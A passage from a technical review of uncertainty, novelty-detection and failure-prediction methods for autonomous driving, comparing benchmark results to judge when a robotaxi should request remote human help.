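The ensembles did better on every task but still failed at more than half of the roundabouts. Each task had between 40 and 110 runs, and for unusual turns the difference is within the reported errors.

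The researchers also collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign, but the single model's own rating of its path was not. The researchers chose the four-second window with human reaction times in mind, so it does not show how early a warning could come. Four seconds is about long enough for a car at 25 mph to stop with moderate braking, but would rarely be long enough for a remote agent to understand the scene and answer.

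When the variance crossed the threshold, the system could call on an expert, and success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of expert demonstrations. But the expert was CARLA's autopilot, a program that answers immediately, unlike a remote agent. It also supplied a complete path, which many requests to a robotaxi center don't require. Filos and colleagues set the threshold to keep missed cases at a chosen level, which conformal methods can do with formal guarantees. The number of false alarms then depends on how well the variance separates safe scenes from dangerous ones.

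*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a later system that also seeks advice when uncertainty is high, but treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Its epistemic score measures disagreement across an ensemble about how well the possible actions will turn out. Its aleatoric score covers only the bad outcomes of the action the car intends to take.

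### Getting by with one model

An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, about five times the memory and, unless the networks share some parts, about five times the computing on every frame. Driving models have also grown. Vision-language-action (VLA) models take in images and text and output a planned movement, and Alpamayo R1, the driving VLA that Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested in *When and How Severely*, has 10 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the parameters of five copies alone would take up 100 gigabytes. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that many pretrained VLAs did not use dropout in training, so Monte Carlo dropout is not an easy substitute. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) avoids the extra computing on the road by using dropout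 only in training, to steer a simulated car toward situations it handles poorly, but this leaves no score on the road to trigger a call for help.

The main change in recent work is that researchers try to get a useful score from a single model. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that turns random noise into a path, so different noise gives different paths. The planner produces 128 candidate paths at once and runs at 29 frames per second, compared with 33 for the system it builds on. If the candidates differ too much in speed, the car brakes.

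On one CARLA benchmark, this rule cut collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometer and raised the overall driving score from 76.4 to 78.1. On another, with denser traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometer, but the score dropped from 62.6 to 61.9 because more trips ran out of time. The scores varied by four to six points between runs, so both changes in score could be noise.

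The uncertain moments were also poorly suited to remote help. Of the 100 most uncertain situations, 83 involved other road users, often at junctions or during lane changes. Both waiting and going may be reasonable in such situations, which will usually have resolved before an agent responds. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that the variance cannot distinguish this kind of uncertainty from a lack of knowledge.

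VLAs that explain their plans in words offer another possible signal. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog or changes in brightness to 1,996 real driving clips and compared Alpamayo R1's outputs on the altered and clean versions. When the explanation changed, the planned path moved by 21.8 meters on average, compared with 4.1 meters when the explanation stayed the same. The amount of text that changed made almost no difference. A car on the road, however, has no clean version of a foggy image. It could add noise to its own images and check whether the explanation changes, but that would mean running the model at least twice.

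Some of the closest work on asking for help comes from outside driving. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) system that calls an expert when its next action is uncertain. The system completed more tasks when it used a separately trained uncertainty predictor than when it used the entropy of the model's own action probabilities.

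Keller and colleagues, who work with simulated robot arms, compare the model's internal representation of a scene with those of its training examples. Their score is near 1 if the scene is far from all the examples and falls toward 0 if it is close to any of them. The score performed about as well as an ensemble of two models and was up to 50 times faster to compute. But it measures unfamiliarity, so it shares the weaknesses of using novelty as a trigger.

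Their way of testing the score may be more useful to a robotaxi company than the score itself. The score picks a fixed number of situations to hand to a stronger model, which stands in for a human, and they count how many more tasks succeed. A situation that is just as hard for the stronger model adds nothing to the count, so the test comes close to measuring whether help would improve the outcome. On the standard benchmark, the results depended mostly on whether a score could recognize tasks with little training data, and gave little evidence about whether it could predict which attempts at the same task would fail. In driving, such a score might identify roundabouts as a weak spot without showing which approach to a roundabout warrants a call for help.

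## Novelty detection as a signal

A novelty score, unlike perception confidence, compares the new input with a record of the training data. That record can be the data's average and spread, stored examples, or a network trained to reproduce the data. Some monitors score the whole image, while others score each pixel or each tracked object.

### Distance from the training data

Monitors usually compare features, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image before producing its output. They rarely compare raw pixels, because a small camera movement changes most of them. Two photographs of cyclists should have similar features even if few of their pixels match.

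The simplest score is the distance between the new input's features and the average features of the training data. Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how much each feature normally varies. For a feature vector z, a training mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary separately and together, the squared distance is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For two uncorrelated features with a mean of zero and variances of 4 and 0.25, the formula divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance and adds the results. The squared distance is 4/4, or 1, for the point (2, 0) and 4/0.25, or 16, for the point (0, 2). Both points are two units from the mean, but the training data hardly varies in the direction of the second. With several classes, the monitor can calculate the distance to each class's mean and use the smallest.

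The mean can be a poor summary of the training data, though. If a feature is close to −3 in all daytime training images and close to 3 in all nighttime ones, an input with a value of 0 sits exactly at the mean and has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no training image resembles it. Nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem by measuring how far the input is from the closest training example, about three units in this case, but the car has to store the examples and search them for every frame.

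PixOOD, a recent method for finding strange objects on roads, combines the two ideas. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it condenses the training data into 1,000 prototypes for each class. It then divides a new image into small patches and calculates, for each patch and class, the distance to the nearest prototype and the classifier's score. It uses a formula that includes the Mahalanobis distance to determine how typical these two numbers are of the class. A patch gets a high anomaly score only if it is atypical of every class.

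### A test across driving datasets from 2023

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) used Mahalanobis distance to reject doubtful parts of a segmentation, which assigns each pixel a class such as road or person. They tested three networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images mostly from German cities. For each pixel, they measured this distance between the network's 19 class scores and those of correctly labeled training pixels in the predicted class, and discarded the pixel if the distance was too large.

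The test measured how many pixels a network could keep while holding its risk to 15%. Risk is one minus the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where overlap is their shared area divided by their combined area. The researchers' example of a safety requirement was that the network keep at least 50% of pixels.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, small | DeepLab, large |
|---|---|---|---|
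| Cityscapes, other cities | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 86% | 46% | 93% |
| A2D2, southern Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

No network met the requirement on the last three sets, partly because the datasets differ in more than the streets they show. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, and some BDD100K cameras point in other directions. The monitor also made some results worse. On several sets, a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's risk because the monitor discarded correct pixels faster than wrong ones.

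The networks' designs date from 2017 and 2018, so the percentages are weak evidence about current perception. They also overstated performance at the time, because the researchers fitted the range of thresholds to each test image, which they acknowledge a car could not do on the road.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Developers train it only on normal driving, so it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor calculates the error by averaging the squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels. If three pixels have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and the autoencoder returns 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, the squared differences are 0.01, 0 and 0.04, and the error is about 0.017.

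The monitor can also keep a separate reconstruction error for each pixel. *DOODLER* (2021) uses these errors to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to an unfamiliar input. One intended use is to alert a human operator, who could then see which part of the image caused the alarm. This would also help a remote agent, who would otherwise have to search several camera feeds to find the reason for a high score. However, the estimate requires errors from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so developers must collect some unfamiliar examples in advance.

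De Martino and colleagues note that reconstruction-based detection tends to raise false alarms on complex or repetitive textures, which are hard to rebuild even when they are familiar. It may also miss a dangerous object that is visually simple, such as a plain gray box on a gray road, because an autoencoder can rebuild it well.

### Small objects in large images

A score averaged over the whole image can also miss small objects. Suppose the average reconstruction error is 0.010 on normal street images. A crate in the lane has ten times that error but covers only 0.1% of the image, so it raises the average by less than 1%, to 0.01009. A light mist that raises the error everywhere by half brings the average to 0.015. A threshold low enough to catch the crate would also trigger an alarm in the mist, and probably on many ordinary images.

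Features from large pretrained models reduce this problem, because an object can change them more than its size in the image would suggest. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compared four such models in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. CLIP learned to match images with text, DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and Grounding DINO finds objects described in words. The researchers modeled the distribution of features in the Cityscapes training images and scored new images by how well their features fit it.

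The best combination used Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow, a network that transforms the features into a bell-shaped distribution so that software can calculate how probable a new image is. The study's FPR95 treats normal images as the positives, so it is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as normal when the monitor accepts 95% of normal ones. The table converts this into recall at a false-alarm rate of 5% per image.

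| Features and score | Real road hazards | Artificially inserted objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, normalizing flow | 84% | 98% |
| Grounding DINO, similarity to the average image | 48% | 18% |
| Same type of network trained on ImageNet, normalizing flow | 56% | 47% |
| Segmentation network, nearest neighbor | 22% | 9% |

Both the features and the normalizing flow mattered. Grounding DINO's features were of little use with a crude score, and the flow did much worse with features from a network trained on ImageNet's ordinary photographs. The 84% may somewhat overstate how well the monitor detects hazards, because the images with hazards come from a different dataset than the normal ones, and some of the alarms could be due to the location rather than the hazards.

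At the same false-alarm rate, the same monitor flagged 98% of real night images, 96% of snow images and 65% of rain images. On a snowy night, a remote center could not tell from the alarm alone whether there was also a crate in the lane.

Keser and colleagues also checked whether perception made more errors on unfamiliar images. They ran segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on images from Indian roads, then kept only the quarter of the images that looked most like Cityscapes. For one network, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. Novelty was therefore related to error, but discarding three-quarters of the images improved the overlap by only about six percentage points.

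CLIP also lets developers describe what is normal in words. In *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Mao, Jhong and colleagues (2024) wrote sentences about normal and abnormal driving conditions and scored how closely each camera image matched each sentence. They used these scores as the image's features and raised an alarm when an image was far from the average of the normal images. Engineers can interpret each score, unlike most neural network features.

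In simulated driving, the best version reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for ResNet, an ordinary image network, and 73.7 for an older autoencoder-based monitor. Half the test images were abnormal, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 66.7, which makes these results less impressive than they look. In rain, the best text-based version scored 67.1. The tests covered weather, lighting and image faults, but not strange objects.

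### Scoring every pixel

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel its own score, so it can detect a small object without relying on a shift in an average. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) divides the methods by whether they retrain the existing segmentation network and whether they train with examples of strange objects. Some methods classify whole regions instead of separate pixels. The network proposes masks, or outlines, and gives each one a class. These methods treat a pixel as anomalous if no mask of a known class covers it.

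Two benchmarks dominate this research. SegmentMeIfYouCan has an anomaly track, with 100 varied images in which strange objects fill about 14% of the pixels, and an obstacle track, in which they fill 0.12%. The other benchmark is *Fishyscapes* (Blum, 2019). Its Static part contains Cityscapes images with objects pasted in, and its Lost & Found part contains images of real road hazards, filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes.

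In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) compare their system with earlier ones on both benchmarks. LARAD first marks every region where the segmentation network's top class probability is below 0.9, and a small additional network then processes only those regions. To train it, the researchers took roadside objects in Cityscapes and moved them onto the road, so the objects' textures were familiar and only their position was wrong. Adding more than 6,000 of these images raised average precision on a third benchmark, RoadAnomaly, from 92.1% to 94.1%.

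The table gives per-pixel FPR95, in percent, for LARAD, PixOOD and three older methods. PEBAL (2022) scores pixels, and RbA (2023) and UNO (2024) use masks.

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle | Fishyscapes, Lost & Found | Fishyscapes, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 40.8 | 12.7 | – | – |
| RbA | 11.6 | 0.5 | 6.3 | – |
| UNO | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| PixOOD | 54.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – |
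| LARAD | 2.5 | 0.07 | 11.6 | 0.04 |

Methods have improved greatly since 2022, but none is best on every benchmark. PixOOD has by far the lowest FPR95 on Lost & Found and the highest on the anomaly track. LARAD shows nearly the opposite pattern. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to the very small, isolated obstacles common in Lost & Found.

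Pretrained vision-language models also do well. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 2.3% on Fishyscapes Static. The second paper also reports SegmentMeIfYouCan results for plain softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, with F1 scores below 15 out of 100 on the anomaly track and below 12 on the obstacle track. Neither method is competitive on its own at this task.

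### What happens outside the road region

Many of these low rates depend on which pixels are scored. De Martino and colleagues point out that the standard tests score only the road region and ignore sky, buildings and vegetation. They had complete labels for the original Lost and Found dataset, so they could score the same detector, a small version of PixOOD, on the road region alone and on the whole image.

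On the road region, its FPR95 was 1.8% and its average precision 87.5%. On the full frame, FPR95 rose to 70.5% and average precision fell to 0.2%, close to that of a random ranking of the pixels. When set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, the detector therefore flags about 1.5 million pixels in a typical full-frame image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels.

A car could apply the same restriction and search for anomalies only on the road. The road-aware method does this, and its FPR95 on the obstacle track was 2.4 percentage points lower than that of a similar method. The restriction is sensible for debris, but the search would miss a deer on the verge until it stepped onto the road. The method also relies on another perception model to find the road, and that model may exclude a strange object from the road region along with the background.

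Even on the road, the error rate per pixel doesn't determine how often a vehicle would raise a false alarm. If the road fills 15% of the frame, 1.8% of it is nearly 6,000 pixels, which could form one false object or be scattered specks that software can easily filter out. The benchmarks also consist of selected images, most of which contain something strange, so good scores on them may not transfer to a whole day of driving.

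Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. De Martino and colleagues moved all of PixOOD's calculations onto the graphics processor and got 75 frames per second on a computer meant for vehicles, up from about 4. But their images were 640 pixels wide, whereas the Lost and Found results used the full 2,048. On a railway dataset, reducing the width from 1,792 to 640 pixels raised the FPR95 of the same type of model from 30% to 37%. LARAD runs at about 14 frames per second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

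### Tracked objects with impossible speeds

A monitor can also look for novelty in the list of objects that perception passes to the planner. In *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026) did this with nuScenes recordings. The list records each object as a short history of positions, speeds and directions. The researchers hid four moments of each history and trained a network to predict its own internal summary of the missing moments from the rest. The network learns what normal movement looks like without needing labels. A standard outlier detector then compares the summary of each new object with those from training.

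No public dataset has labeled anomalies of this kind, so the researchers made them. They copied the 3,841 test objects and added about 5 meters per second to each copy's speed at a single moment. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per object, the monitor caught 23.4% of the altered objects, and at 5% it caught 52.9%. To catch 95%, it had to flag 52.8% of the normal objects. When the same outlier detector worked on the raw histories, it caught about 1% of the altered objects at the 1% false-alarm rate and about 5% at the 5% rate, which is no better than chance.

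Fertig and colleagues conclude that the monitor remains useful within a strict limit on false alarms, but a rate of 1% per object is not very strict on a busy street. The standard nuScenes test set covers 50 minutes of driving, so 3,841 objects are about 77 a minute. At 1%, one car would raise roughly 46 false alarms an hour, far too many for calls to a remote center. The researchers don't propose such calls and intend the manufacturer to analyze the flagged objects later.

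A simple limit on plausible acceleration might also catch many of the artificial errors, but the study did not compare the monitor with one. nuScenes gives an object's state twice a second, so a jump of 5 meters per second from one state to the next implies an acceleration of about 10 meters per second squared, roughly as hard as a car can brake in an emergency. The result also does not show whether the monitor would detect strange behavior that perception measures correctly, such as a car driving the wrong way.

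### Harmless novelty and a test with a remote center

Any novelty score can be high for something that does not matter. Mu and colleagues show two of LARAD's false alarms, a carriage and some distant mountains, which had not appeared in the training scenes. Mahalanobis distance can exaggerate such differences. If all the training roads ran through flat country, any feature that responds to mountains would have low variance, and the formula would give it a large weight.

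One remedy is to add the harmless thing to the training data so that it is no longer novel. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes a recording for later retraining at every alarm and links the car to a remote control center. Its anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and related networks to look for camera images unlike the training data. An alarm also triggers a safety response in the car, such as an emergency stop or a switch to simpler perception software that does not use machine learning. If the car cannot resolve the problem, the design calls for an alert that hands control and responsibility to a human at the center. That person can change the driving mode, stop the car, drive it remotely or send someone to it, which goes well beyond remote assistance.

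The researchers tested the monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot, where a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The perception model's training data included pedestrians, but none lying down. The monitor flagged the person as an anomaly, the car made an emergency stop, and the system recorded the scene. After retraining on the recording, the perception model recognized the person as a pedestrian, and a second run produced neither an alarm nor an emergency stop.

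A separate test used a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar model found no vehicle. A second monitor, which compares the two models in the area the car is about to enter, detected the disagreement and stopped the car. This method needs no record of normal scenes, so it would not react to a new kind of object if both models agreed on it.

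The evaluation was purely qualitative, with no rates of misses or false alarms. The two monitors ran in separate tests, and the researchers did not try the switch to simpler perception. They viewed the sensor data through the control center's interface, but the emergency stops were automatic and the tests did not measure whether a remote human could have helped.

It is also unclear whether the second run was a success. Retraining is a good way to stop alarms about mountains, but a person lying in front of the car is in just as much danger the second time. Without the novelty alarm, the planner has to stop for the person, and a different trigger has to call for help. Aslam and colleagues do not report how the car responded to the person once the scene no longer set off the alarm.

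## Predicting failure from past errors and takeovers

To build a failure predictor, developers collect recordings in which the driving system made an error or a human took over, and they label the seconds before each of these events as leading to failure. They then train a second model to distinguish those seconds from recordings of uneventful driving. On the road, this model receives the latest few seconds of data and outputs a probability of failure.

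A model trained on past errors and takeovers can flag a familiar scene, such as a busy left turn, if the car often fails there. It can also learn to ignore unfamiliar but harmless scenes.

### Errors measured against human drivers

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) may describe the earliest version of this idea for a driving model. The model used front-camera video and recent speed and steering to predict what a human driver would do. A scene counted as hazardous if the model's steering angle or speed would differ from the human's by more than a set amount at any time in the next two seconds.

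The researchers divided about 150,000 sequences recorded in Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part and the failure predictor on the driving model's errors in the second, then tested both on the third. A model makes fewer errors on its own training data, so a failure predictor trained on those errors would have learned from data that understated how often the model fails.

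The test simulated a car that hands the most hazardous scenes to a human, up to a fixed share of driving time. The table gives the reported safety gain compared with a car that hands over at regular intervals for the same share of time.

| Human share of driving time | Error above 5° or 2 km/h | Error above 7° or 3 km/h | Error above 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 23% | 53% |
| 25% | 19% | 65% | 154% |
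| 40% | 35% | 116% | 350% |

The gains appear to be based on comparing the numbers of failures that remain. If so, using the predictor to give the human a quarter of the driving time removed about 70% of the failures under the loosest definition, whereas regular handovers would remove 25%. The predictor also did better than handovers based on Monte Carlo dropout. Hecker and colleagues suspect that noise in the recorded steering and speed explains the smaller gains under the strict definition.

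These "failures" are only disagreements between the model and the driver, though, and many were probably harmless. The model disagreed with the driver most often at intersections, partly because it had no planned route and so could not tell which way the driver meant to turn. A quarter of the driving time is also far more than any remote center could handle.

### Takeovers by safety drivers

The Munich doctoral thesis *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) used real takeovers instead. BMW test cars drove around the city in a prototype automated mode for six months, each with a safety driver at the wheel. The recordings contained 2,549 disengagements, in which either the driver took over or the car's own safety system returned control to the driver. Test drives need safety drivers anyway, so collecting these labels takes little extra work.

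Kuhn used the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second stretches of uneventful driving. A longer period might allow earlier warnings, but a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 meters in ten seconds, so the cause of the disengagement could still be far away. Each prediction used three seconds of data, so the earliest came seven seconds before the disengagement.

| Input | Accuracy |
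|---|---|
| Speed, steering angle, acceleration and rotation | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Front camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

Planned paths are useful because a plan can change before the car's motion does. In one recording, the car kept planning a move to the left with ever sharper turns, but it stayed on the right until the safety driver took over. On average, the planned paths bent almost twice as much in the last four seconds before a disengagement as in uneventful driving. Planned paths were the better predictor more than three seconds before a disengagement, and the car's motion was slightly better in the last three seconds.

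The combined model predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15%. That much warning could be useful for remote help, but half of the test sequences ended in a disengagement, far more than in normal driving. If 15% of ordinary ten-second stretches raised an alarm, a car would raise 54 false alarms an hour. The motion-based model also seems to have learned to associate low speed with failure, because cars tended to slow down before a disengagement. It often mistook slow, uneventful driving for an approaching failure.

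However, the thesis's results are a good argument for collecting failure data. The best image-based model reached an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.635 on the same task for disagreement among five steering networks and 0.578 for the difference between the car's steering and a separate network's prediction. Neither alternative learns from recorded failures, which makes both easier to apply to a new car but apparently much worse at predicting when a safety driver will step in.

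Kuhn also applied the idea to individual parts of the pipeline. He trained a network on the errors of a segmentation network to mark pixels that were probably misclassified. Extrapolating from a series of these error maps predicted segmentation errors up to half a second ahead. This is far too short for a remote agent, but the car itself can use such predictions. In another experiment, a monitor for each sensor estimated how likely that sensor was to cause errors in the object detector, and the car gave less weight to sensors with a higher estimated risk. This improved detection performance by 4.6% without human help.

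### Finding missed objects in a detector's activations

An object that the detector misses has no confidence score, but the activations inside the network may still show that the detector is performing poorly. Labels for training a monitor that reads these activations are easy to produce, because developers can run the detector on images in which annotators have already marked every object and label the images where it missed one.

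Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the activations of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, with features of the same image from DINO, the model that learned from images without labels. The monitor has three steps:

1. A small network combines the detector's activations with the DINO features and condenses the result into a list of 64 numbers. A second network does the same for the DINO features alone.
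2. The monitor calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists.
3. If the similarity is too low, the monitor raises an alarm.

Training makes the two lists similar when the detector found every person in the image and dissimilar when it missed someone. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost never similar enough to avoid an alarm, so an unfamiliar image that produces erratic features should also tend to trigger one.

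The monitor was trained and tested on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the 2,693 test images. When the monitor was set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. When each of three novelty scores replaced the monitor, the figure was between 65.1% and 65.5%, hardly better than with no monitor.

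Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with other trained classifiers is fairer, because the novelty scores were computed without examples of failures. A classifier using only the DINO features reached 69.1%. One that used both sources but replaced the cosine similarity with an ordinary classification layer reached 83.7%. The similarity measure therefore adds less than one percentage point, and most of the improvement comes from the failure labels and the combination of the two sources.

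The 84.5% figure leaves out everyone in the rejected images, so it is not the share of missed people that trigger an alarm. The monitor also does not locate the people whom the detector missed. The COCO test images contain four people on average, and a detector is more likely to miss someone in a crowd than in a portrait, so the monitor may partly be recognizing crowds. Zimmermann and colleagues mention querying a human operator as one response to an alarm, but a busy crosswalk would be a poor reason to do so.

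On driving data, a similar approach has worked much less well. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a lidar detector on nuScenes recordings. It reduces each channel of the detector's activations to five statistics, including the average and maximum, and a small network processes these statistics over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses any road user in a corridor 50 meters long and 11 meters wide in front of the car. This happened in 15% of the test frames.

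TRIM's best version reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor using only one frame and 0.617 for a nearest-neighbor novelty score. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance, at 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to get a high score.

| Error frames caught | Harmless frames that raise an alarm |
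|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

Even the first row would not work as a trigger for calls. At two frames a second, it would flag about 1,460 harmless frames an hour. Software could merge neighboring alarms, but the number would have to fall by a factor of a thousand or more. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM only as an addition to other evidence, one that needs little computation. Its final network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time needed to extract the activations.

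A version of TRIM was also tested on predicting errors before they happened. Its AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame and 0.687 for a frame 1.5 seconds later. The later score may reflect persistent errors rather than foresight, since a detector that misses a half-hidden cyclist now will often still miss that cyclist a second later.

### BATON and the drivers of assisted cars

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests takeover prediction on everyday trips, using 162.1 hours of driving by 150 people, with 1,793 takeovers. The cars' assistance systems could steer and control speed while the driver kept watching the road. Nearly all the takeovers (96%) came from cars that combined steering by openpilot, an open-source assistance system, with the car's own adaptive cruise control.

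These drivers are an imperfect substitute for remote agents. They sit in the car and are responsible for it the whole time, and they may take over because they want to leave the freeway. At least 92.5% of the takeovers began with the driver braking, accelerating or steering. A remote agent usually gets involved when the car requests help, often just to answer a question. BATON can therefore show how hard it is to predict a human takeover, but it provides little evidence of how well a robotaxi could recognize that it needs advice.

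The benchmark separates detecting takeovers from anticipating them, two tasks that earlier work tended to mix. In both, a model receives five seconds of data and predicts whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds. For detection, the data includes the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, so the model can detect a takeover that has already begun. For anticipation, Wang and colleagues removed those signals and used only data from at least one second before the driver acted. The table gives the best result for each measure.

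| | Detection | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.514 | 0.070 |
| Average precision of random guessing | 0.120 | 0.035 |
| Takeovers caught at 0.5 false alarms per hour | 27% | 1% |
| Takeovers caught at 1 false alarm per hour | 28% | 2% |
| Takeovers caught at 2 false alarms per hour | 32% | 2% |

The best anticipation model caught two of 92 takeovers at one false alarm per hour. If all of Waymo's cars were driving, even that false alarm rate would mean about 3,000 needless calls an hour. Detection was much better, but only because the driver was often already acting. Its average precision per takeover was 0.72 when only the steering assistance switched off, but 0.05 when steering and speed control switched off together, which Wang and colleagues consider the most safety-relevant case.

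Anticipation remained poor even with more data and larger models. BATON reports that average precision never rose above 0.070, even with 60 seconds of input, added video features and a model trained to imitate another that had access to the driver's actions. It concludes that the recordings lack the necessary information and suggests measuring the driver's gaze or physiology. That is impossible in an empty robotaxi, but predicting when the vehicle needs help does not require guessing a driver's intentions. The need depends on the scene and the software, and may be easier to predict, though BATON does not settle whether it is.

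Wang and colleagues also compared their models with a predictor already in use, the driving model in openpilot, which estimates the probability that the driver will disengage the system. They recovered these estimates from the logs of five test routes. On the detection task, openpilot's predictor had an average precision of 0.293, compared with 0.122 for random guessing and 0.771 for one of the benchmark's simpler models. However, the five routes contained only 30 takeovers, and the simpler model had direct access to the driver's pedals and steering, which may explain much of its lead. Only three takeovers remained for the anticipation task, too few for a comparison.

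### Misleading and outdated labels

A takeover reflects a person's judgment that something was wrong or about to go wrong. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons not to treat disengagement counts as a measure of safety. These reasons concern fleet-wide statistics, but most also apply to takeovers used as training labels.

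Some takeovers are unnecessary. A safety driver may take over because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar traffic pattern, or because the ride is uncomfortable. A model trained on such cases learns to predict when safety drivers get nervous. The usual tests won't reveal this, because they count an alarm before a needless takeover as correct.

Other dangerous moments never lead to a takeover. Zhao and colleagues describe situations that neither the car nor the driver recognizes as dangerous and that end well by luck. These are worse for training than missing data, because the recordings go into the uneventful set and the model learns that such situations are safe. If the model raises an alarm in a similar situation during testing, the alarm counts as false.

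The labels can also change as the car improves. Zhao and colleagues expect drivers who trust a system more to pay less attention and intervene more slowly. A month of test driving with few takeovers might therefore mean better software or less alert drivers.

Labels based on a detector's errors avoid these problems because they do not depend on anyone's decision to intervene. But they treat errors of very different importance alike. In Zimmermann and colleagues' data, one missed person in the background gives the whole image an unsafe label. Yatbaz and colleagues count only road users in the corridor ahead, which is closer to what matters for driving. But their labels do not distinguish a cyclist the detector missed from one it placed more than three meters from the true position.

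Software updates cause a different problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that an update can make a car less reliable even if the long-term trend is toward fewer disengagements, and that a forecast based on the trend will not reflect this until new failures occur. A failure predictor has the same weakness because it was trained on the old software's failures. It can also raise needless alarms. A predictor trained on Motional's calls from 2022, for example, could have kept flagging static obstacles that the improved cars could pass.

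None of these studies measures how quickly such labels go out of date. BATON covers many versions of openpilot, but every version series in its test data also appears in its training data.

Some labels are much easier to renew than others. After updating a detector, developers can run it on the same annotated images, record its new errors and retrain the monitor. Hecker and colleagues' method allows something similar, because a new driving model can make predictions for old recordings of human drivers. Takeovers are harder to replace, because an old recording shows what the old software did and when the safety driver took over, and the new software might never have got into that situation. Developers would need new test drives or a realistic simulation, and at BMW it took six months of driving to collect about 2,500 cases. A company that updates its software every few weeks may never have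 a large set of takeovers from the current version.

### Failures that nobody has recorded

On familiar data, failure predictors clearly outperform novelty scores. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor reached an AUROC of 0.929 on COCO, compared with 0.543 for the best novelty score. TRIM also outperformed novelty scores, but by a smaller margin. These results fit the earlier objection to novelty as a trigger, since most errors in these tests occurred on ordinary scenes.

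The advantage shrinks when the images are unfamiliar. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the monitor on six sets of unusual images, including cartoons, sketches and photographs taken in rain, snow or fog, and kept the alarm threshold from the ordinary photographs. The monitor's average AUROC fell to 0.803, while that of the best novelty score rose to 0.689. Among accepted images, the detector found 34.2% of people on average with the monitor, 32.8% with the nearest-neighbor novelty score and 29.1% with no monitor. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images as well, but its results contradict this. In bad weather, the condition most relevant to driving, the monitor raised the share of people found in accepted images from 66.1% to 71.4%.

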